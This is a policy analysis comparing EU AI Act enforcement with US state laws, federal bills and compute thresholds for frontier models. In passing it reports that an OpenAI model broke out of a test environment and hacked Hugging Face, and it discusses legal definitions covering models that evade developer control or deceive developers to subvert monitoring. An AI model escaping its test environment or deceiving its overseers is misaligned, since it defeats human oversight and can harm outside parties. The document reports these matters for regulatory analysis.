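Washington has not blocked access to a model while Brussels was legally demanding it. The US Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and the European Commission's power to demand access began on 2 August. By early December, the Commission had asked developers for information but had not demanded access to a model. The summer's dispute over who should get Mythos was political, and only Washington had legal powers to use at the time.

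The company might have ways to resolve the conflict. Commerce could exempt the AI Office, just as it exempted Anthropic's trusted partners two weeks after the original order. That would be the quickest solution, but the EU could then inspect an American model only with American permission.

Article 92 lets the Commission use independent experts, so it could also appoint US citizens who work in the US. They could probably send Brussels a general finding that the model is dangerous, but a detailed account of an attack the model had devised might itself be controlled technology. The Commission may not like this option much either. It complained in its July action plan that most leading external evaluators are based outside the EU, and it wants to set up a European evaluation capacity in 2027.

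Export law clearly covers model weights and source code, so a company would have a strong reason to refuse to hand them over. But its reason for refusing API access would depend on Commerce's new and untested view of remote use. The Commission would therefore do better, at least at first, to ask for API access with the safeguards removed than for source code.

It is unclear whether the AI Act would apply to Mythos 5 at all. The Act binds companies that place a model on the EU market, and in July Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 only to approved US organisations. Anthropic could have argued that the Commission therefore had no right to inspect it. If that argument held, an American ban that kept a model out of Europe would also prevent European regulators from inspecting it. But Anthropic was selling Fable 5 in Europe, and the two products share one underlying model. The Commission could reply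 that its powers cover that model, whatever safeguards a particular version has. This reply seems stronger, since the Act regulates models separately from the products built on them, but no court has considered the question.

If everything else failed, the Commission would probably not start with a fine. Punishing an American company for obeying American law would invite retaliation from Trump, and it would not give the AI Office access to the model. The Commission might instead try to restrict the model in Europe until officials could check it. That would protect the public if the model was dangerous, but European customers would lose it, just as they lost Fable 5 in June.

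### Can developers share models with other governments?

Trump's voluntary framework could cause a milder version of the same problem even without export controls. If it stops developers from showing a new model to foreign governments during the American review, European regulators and testers would have to wait.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a "trusted partner" with early access. The EU and the White House declined to comment. The question was still open in October, according to Conner.

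The framework was complete by early August, and ENISA received both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra afterwards, so the framework evidently does not forbid all sharing after a model's release. Whether it allows sharing before release is less certain. The British institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch in June, but the framework did not exist then.

Access before release matters more for safety, because a developer can still fix a problem or cancel the launch. It also matters for EU law, because signatories of the Code of Practice normally have to bring in qualified outside evaluators, and few organisations are as qualified as the British institute. An American rule against early foreign access would shrink an already small pool of evaluators, though a developer could still comply by hiring American ones.

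Neither ENISA nor, reportedly, the British institute had received Mythos 5.1 by September, which may be a first sign of such a rule. Anthropic's own caution or a slow negotiation like the one over Mythos 5 would explain this equally well.

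## What do US state laws and bills in Congress add?

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, duties that resemble those in the EU's Code of Practice. None lets a regulator test a model or order a company to withdraw it. The Trump administration wants Congress to override such laws, and members of both parties have proposed federal rules for frontier models. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

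### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 contains neither rule and mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing about risk.

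The law covers "frontier developers", which train foundation models with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

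- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The cyberattack category covers only attacks without human oversight, so it may not include one in which criminals direct a model step by step against a power grid. The EU's Code has no such limit.

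A large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework on its website, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. The company must explain in the framework how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. It must also explain how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

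The company picks the thresholds itself, as it does under the EU's Code, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. It must review the framework every year. It can weaken its commitments, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

Developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or national security.

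Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) lists this reporting among the law's main requirements. The summaries are valuable because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and the public report is due only at release.

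The same office receives reports of "critical safety incidents", a narrowly defined category. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The only other incidents covered are harm caused by a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

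Nobody was reported hurt in OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July. The duty to report it in California would therefore probably depend on whether breaking out of a test environment counts as deceiving the developer, which lawyers could argue either way. OpenAI did notify the EU under the AI Act.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or certain people within the company, about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or about a breach of the law. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

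California's Attorney General enforces the disclosure duties through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The European Commission could fine Alphabet up to about 12,000 times that amount.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was tougher when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the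 ban and brought the Act close to California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, report safety incidents, and file disclosures with the state (Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

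New York's Act differs from California's law mainly in its regulator. It gives the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to write further rules and enforce the Act, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services mostly receives reports. The New York department could therefore add requirements without a new statute, provided it stays within the powers the Act gives it.

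Illinois went furthest with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The whistleblower rules and a duty to file disclosures with the state apply from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties apply from 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

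*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework. This makes it harder to publish impressive commitments and ignore them. But a company that promises little can pass easily, and a company could comply fully and still have a dangerous model.

### How close are the state laws to the EU's Code?

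| | California | New York | Illinois | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published from 2028 | Full copy to the AI Office |
| Serious incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside scrutiny | Company describes how it uses assessors | Company describes how it uses assessors | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluation of the model, with exceptions |
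| Regulator can test the model | No | No | No | Yes |
| Regulator can order its withdrawal | No | No | No | Yes |

A company that has signed the EU's Code has already done most of the safety planning that the state laws require. Under both systems, it decides which capabilities would be dangerous, explains its safeguards, protects its model weights and prepares for incidents. The Code also covers manipulation, which the states' definition of catastrophic risk leaves out, and calls for companies to look for other risks to society.

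State laws make more information public than the EU's Code does. Under the Code, a company only has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports, and only when these help reduce systemic risk. California requires the company to publish its framework on its website, where journalists, rivals and its own staff can compare its promises with its behaviour. But they can't see what the company has redacted, and California has no equivalent of the EU's AI Office, with technical staff to question what the company has written.

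The biggest gap between the EU and California rules is in what officials can do about a dangerous model. Suppose a developer publishes a framework and releases a model that outside researchers find can help design a pathogen. The Commission could demand access, evaluate the model and order the developer to restrict it. California's Attorney General could act under SB 53 only if the developer had broken its framework, misled the public or missed a report. Even then, the law provides only for a penalty, and the model could stay on sale.

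### Washington's attempt to displace state law

Federal law prevails over conflicting state law only if it is a statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised, so a president cannot displace a state statute simply by signing an order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy organisation, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025 on similar grounds.

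Trump's order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Justice Department had to create a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department had to list the most burdensome laws and attach conditions to some broadband grants. Other agencies had to consider whether their existing powers allowed them to preempt state rules.

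The main court fight so far concerns Colorado, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* calls the test case. Colorado's original AI law dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. A ruling on that subject would do little to settle whether a state may require a developer to publish a safety framework.

A challenge to SB 53 itself would probably rest on interstate commerce or free speech. The commerce argument looks weak because in 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a California law against selling pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The speech argument is better, since in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and other disputed content. SB 53 also compels companies to speak, though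 describing cybersecurity and test results is less political than describing content moderation.

In March 2026, the White House recommended in a legislative framework that Congress preempt state laws that unduly burden AI. It argued that states should not regulate AI development at all because such development is inherently interstate. Democratic Senator Brian Schatz's GUARDRAILS Act would instead repeal the December order. The bill had five Democratic cosponsors in the Senate and a companion bill in the House (Senator Schatz's office's *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*).

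In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which combined federal duties with preemption of state laws. States would have lost the power to regulate AI development for three years but kept their power over how people deploy and use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could displace the laws of all three states, because those laws impose duties on developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

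In return, the draft would have created federal requirements for frontier models and given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, a basis in statute. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), makes a model's anticipated benefits part of the test for whether its developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough. That would give companies room to defend a risky model that was also very useful.

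The sponsors revised their plan and introduced it in July as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with two more members from each party. It would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reports from the largest developers. In a press release on Capitol Releases, Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor, praised its uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork." Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, had worried about the June draft but welcomed the new bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in another release there.

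### Federal duties for frontier developers

Senators were more willing to give the government power over releases. On 24 September, Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost up to about $91 million.

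Developers would also have to share new models with the government before release, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026). The bill is stricter on this point than the AI Act, which requires a developer to provide the model itself only if the Commission asks.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. This is probably the bill that Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Semafor reported in September that Cruz described its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".

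State laws require disclosure but include no power to intervene, which some of the federal proposals would add. In return, the Senate negotiators wanted federal law to preempt state law, which many safety groups consider too great a concession. On 16 September, a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Consumer Reports wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory standards and independent audits. The coalition also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

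The table gives each proposal's last reported step. None had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Main effect | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| GUARDRAILS Act | Repeals the December 2025 order | Introduced in both chambers by May |
| Great American AI Act | Federal frontier duties and three-year preemption | Discussion draft in June, since revised as the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Transparency, independent evaluation and incident reports, with narrower preemption | Referred to House committees on 23 July |
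| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune bill | Rules on catastrophic risk | Private draft in September |
| Coons–Britt bill | Disclosure duties enforced by the Federal Trade Commission | Announced on 24 September |
| Schatz–Warner bill | AI Safety Board and government access before release | Introduced on 24 September, with no committee vote scheduled by 8 October |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for that bill, and *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that two senators from each party backed the disclosure bill. Bipartisan support was not enough to get the bills passed. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). At the end of September, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation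 (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Schatz, Warner and Andy Kim tried to force a Senate vote on their Safety Board bill, but it did not pass.

### What the Democrats' win changes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

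The new majority will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings and votes. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, will probably succeed Cruz as its chair. In October she published principles for AI legislation that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). Democratic-led committees can also subpoena officials, which might reveal more about the White House's unpublished testing framework than Protect Democracy's lawsuit has so far.

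But Trump can still veto bills, and most legislation needs 60 of 100 Senate votes. Democrats have less reason than before to give up strong state laws for a weak federal one, and Trump has little reason to sign strict federal rules that leave the state laws in place. They could still agree on a bill that replaces only the states' frontier laws and offers real testing powers in return. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the result could bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe, but they do not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

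### Closer to Europe, or more divided at home?

Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws amount to a national standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". Davis Wright Tremaine also sees a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate both in those states and in the rest of the country. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Leading developers are therefore unlikely to avoid all three. Levi and colleagues, by contrast, describe the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork".

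For safety frameworks and incident reports, the first view is more convincing. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and Illinois built on both, so a company can write one framework and adapt it. Illinois also bars its cities and counties from adding their own AI rules, and SB 53 lets California accept an equivalent federal system of incident reporting in place of its own. American law therefore already has more in common with the Code than someone who looked only at Trump's orders would think.

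The differences between states are clearer in supervision. A developer will answer to an attorney general in California, a financial regulator in New York and an auditor in Illinois, and each may interpret the same framework differently. The laws could also diverge as New York's regulator writes its rules and other states pass their own versions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that states and countries broadly agree on the outline of frontier regulation but disagree on definitions and scope, and that these disagreements have often held up legislation.

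Preemption would give developers one set of US rules, but it would not necessarily bring the US closer to the EU. If Congress displaced the state laws without creating duties of its own, US law would become more uniform but move further from the Code. A federal statute with mandatory testing would make US law both more uniform and closer to the EU's, but Trump is least likely to sign that version.

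## Which models does each regime cover?

The EU and the US states decide which models to regulate mainly by how many arithmetic operations went into training them. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, while California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26. A model can therefore be in the EU's strictest tier but outside all three state laws. Several leading models probably are, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The White House's voluntary framework uses a classified test of hacking ability rather than a count of operations.

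| Regime | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU, lower tier | More than 10^23 operations, if the model generates language, or makes images or video from text | The Commission normally treats it as a GPAI model |
| EU, upper tier | More than 10^25 operations | The law presumes systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission |
| EU, designation | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models | The upper-tier duties start when the Commission informs the developer |
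| Biden's order (revoked in January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological-sequence data | The developer had to report to the Commerce Department |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 operations, with a revenue test for most duties ($500 million a year in California) | The state's duties apply in full |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | The developer may give the government early access |

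The EU's lower figure, 10^23 operations, is a rule of thumb. The AI Act defines a GPAI model by its "significant generality" and gives no number, so the European Commission supplied one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A model trained with 10^24 operations is still not a GPAI model if it can only transcribe speech. A model below the line can qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

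Biden's thresholds were also provisional, as his order required the Commerce Department to replace them with its own technical conditions. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because models of DNA and proteins are much smaller than language models and could still help someone design a pathogen. The reporting threshold for computing clusters was a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which could in theory complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Commerce's short-lived export rule on model weights also used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

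### Estimating a model's training compute

For a language model with N parameters and D training tokens, the usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND operations. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which brings the total to six.

The Commission's guidelines include a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.7 × 10^23 operations (6 × parameters × tokens). By the same formula, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. A hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would need 4.8 × 10^26.

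| Model | Training compute | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 3.7 × 10^23 | GPAI model, lower tier | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered |
| 2 trillion parameters (imaginary) | 4.8 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model |

The hypothetical model is not especially large by current standards. The highest training compute estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI published by Our World in Data.

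The amount of training data matters as much as the size of the model. One model the Commission gives as an example has 3.8 billion parameters but used 7.5 × 10^22 operations in training, so it falls below the lower EU threshold. Another has 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second. If 10,000 of them run at half that speed, they reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 23 days and the states' threshold of 10^26 in about 234 days. Any company that can rent 10,000 chips for a month can therefore reach the EU's threshold, but reaching the states'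 threshold would take most of a year or a much bigger cluster.

The Commission accepts either method, provided the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith might have used slightly more than 10^25, so estimates could place models near that threshold on either side of it.

### What counts towards the total

The simple formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a routing component sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only about 37 billion of them on each token. The formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 if it includes all the parameters, which is well above the EU's upper line, and 3.3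 × 10^24 if it includes only the active ones, which is well below.

When a model uses only some of its sub-networks in each training pass, only the active ones count toward its training compute. The Commission's general method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations performed in each, and an idle sub-network performs none. The US laws also count the computing power used, so they should lead to the same result. Developers can therefore build very large models with much less compute than the parameter count suggests.

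Synthetic data pushes the EU total up. Suppose a developer has a 400-billion-parameter model write 10 trillion tokens of text, then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on them:

- Writing the text takes only the two-operation prediction step, so it costs 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion, or 8 × 10^24, operations.
- Training the smaller model costs 6 × 70 billion × 10 trillion, or 4.2 × 10^24.

Neither step passes 10^25, but the total of about 1.2 × 10^25 does. The developer must count the compute used to generate text it later discarded, but not the compute used to train the larger model, even though the smaller model benefits from it. This exclusion is generous because distillation, which copies a strong model's abilities into a smaller one, is one of the cheapest ways to make a capable model.

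The Commission also excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, since a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. Read literally, this exclusion would let the developer in the example drop back below the threshold by publishing its 10 trillion tokens.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the successful ones. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Compute used for the adjustments clearly counts, and compute used for failed attempts should too, by the same logic as for discarded synthetic data. Training a separate model to score the attempts does not count, nor does safety testing. A developer that applied 6ND only to its initial training run would miss the compute that counts from reinforcement learning, and the error grows as companies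 use more compute for reinforcement learning.

These broad rules apply only to the EU's upper threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, developers count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

California's SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It has no specific rule on generating synthetic data. The 70-billion-parameter model would therefore probably count as 4.2 × 10^24 operations in California and 1.2 × 10^25 in the EU. Biden's order referred only to the computing power used to train a model and had no detailed counting rules, although it counted integer as well as floating-point operations.

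### Moving in and out of the EU's upper tier

A developer that contests the presumption of systemic risk must prove, with evidence such as benchmark results or forecasts, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question this presumption". It will not accept safeguards as an argument, because a model that refuses to help with weapons still has the underlying ability. The Commission treats such refusals as a way to manage the risk.

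The upper-tier duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end if it agrees with the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts later change substantially.

The standard for counting as one of the most advanced models changes over time. Llama 3.1 405B was near the frontier in 2024, but Meta could now make a fairly strong case that newer models are far more advanced. The Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the compute threshold, which should also help models like this one. Rebuttal can therefore correct for an outdated threshold, but only one model at a time, and each case takes up staff time that the AI Office can hardly spare.

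The Commission can also designate models that fall below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

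Under Article 51, a model that matches the most advanced ones belongs in the upper tier whatever its training compute. But an original developer currently has to notify the Commission only when a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations. A company could therefore train an exceptionally efficient model with 8 × 10^24 operations and be subject to all the upper-tier duties without having to tell the Commission that the model exists. The Commission would have to find out some other way and designate it.

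### When does a modified model get a new provider?

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes its provider under EU law only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, equivalent to training the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of legal documents takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly one five-thousandth of that. The European Commission concedes in its guidelines that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold.

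Many developers keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's figure, its limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other GPAI model. For the largest models, this limit is much lower than the one for modifiers that know the figure. If the original took 9 × 10^26 operations, a modifier that knows this can use up to 3 × 10^26, about 90 times the limit for one that cannot know or estimate it.

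A modifier that passes the threshold only has to document its own changes and new training data, and its copyright policy and data summary only have to cover that data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier also takes on the safety duties.

The one-third rule protects small firms, but it is a poor measure of danger. Someone who downloads an open model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission's actual test is whether a change significantly alters the model's systemic risk, and this kind of training could do so while falling far below the one-third threshold. The guidelines leave room to treat such a person as a provider because the threshold is only indicative.

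The rule applies only when someone other than the original developer trains the model further. When the original developer does so, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations at launch could therefore enter the upper tier after a large update.

California has no one-third rule. SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run together with the compute used in later modifications, so on one reading, a company would become a frontier developer after even light fine-tuning of a model above 10^26 operations. Legislators probably did not intend this result. Most such companies would avoid the heavier duties because their revenue is too low, but a large bank or retailer could easily exceed the revenue threshold.

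### How many models does each line catch?

When the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 operations and another 126 that might be above it, The Stack reported. The total is probably well above 300 by now. Some of these models do only one task, so they are not GPAI models.

Published counts of models above the EU's 10^25 threshold conflict. Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) gives a count of 12, citing an April report from Epoch. A month later, the same site's *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* (2026) gave more than 30, again citing Epoch. It is unlikely that 18 or more models crossed the threshold in a month. The higher figure is more credible because Epoch had already counted over 30 such models in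 June 2025. By the end of 2026, the true number is probably at least several dozen.

Far fewer models exceed 10^26, perhaps one or two dozen. This is a rough guess, because Epoch has no compute figure for about half of the models it considers notable, including many of the newest leading ones. OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google made the seven models with the highest compute estimates.

Anthropic's absence from that list became less surprising on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations. Outsiders had usually guessed too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement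 learning. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

If Nesov is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 because of those models. But the law's duties concern frontier models, so Anthropic would not have to publish a California transparency report for a Claude model below the law's compute threshold, however capable it was. The same model would very likely exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold and fall in the upper tier.

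The hack of Hugging Face may also have fallen outside regulation because of the states' compute threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this happened because the rules relied on 10^26 FLOPs alone. Outsiders can't easily check his claim, because developers usually keep their training compute secret. If he is right, California could not have required a report, even if breaking out of a test environment counts as deceiving the developer.

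### Compute or capability?

The best argument for a compute threshold is that it lets a developer notify the Commission before there is a model to test. Compute is also easy to calculate, so a start-up that has used 10^22 operations can establish in minutes that it falls below the threshold, without hiring experts to check whether its model can design a pathogen.

A capability threshold is much harder to plan around, especially if it is secret. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that classification lets the US government expand or narrow its review without public notice or consultation. But even a public test can be run only on a model that already exists, and its results depend on how skilfully the testers bring out the model's abilities.

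But training compute has become a less accurate guide to what a model can do. Kaplan attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs do not grow much. Better algorithms do not weaken a test of hacking ability, because it measures what the model can do, whether training took 10^24 operations or 10^27.

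OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure between the two, pretraining loss or perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training, so it reflects algorithmic improvements that a count of operations would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for tracking progress and quotes a METR researcher who doubts that it is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone.

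Pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes later. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports examples from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored only 137 to o3's 149. The comparisons are imperfect, since the companies measured loss on different data and the capability tests had different settings, but the 12-point gap in o3's favor is hard to dismiss.

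Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which could create its own safety problems. Anthropic would rather test a model's final capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new systems, with independent evaluators given access to the company's internal processes. This would be more accurate than counting operations, but it would take so much more work that a regulator could not sensibly do it for hundreds of models.

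So compute is still useful for deciding which developers should come forward, and capability tests are better for deciding what to do about their models. EU law provides for both, with a compute-based presumption that evidence about capabilities can overturn. But the Commission has put little effort into the capability part. It placed criteria for systemic risk among the matters to de-prioritise in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The US puts the two triggers in separate, unconnected systems. An efficient model with exceptional hacking ability could fall below the states' compute threshold, and its developer could decline the federal invitation.

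### Should the lines move?

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them "to reflect the state of the art" (text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm). Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September, and a review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026. But according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the Commission had not committed to a change by April, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. The July amendment to the AI Act did not change it.

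In the US, by contrast, the pressure is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because it believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though nobody outside the companies can verify the comparison.

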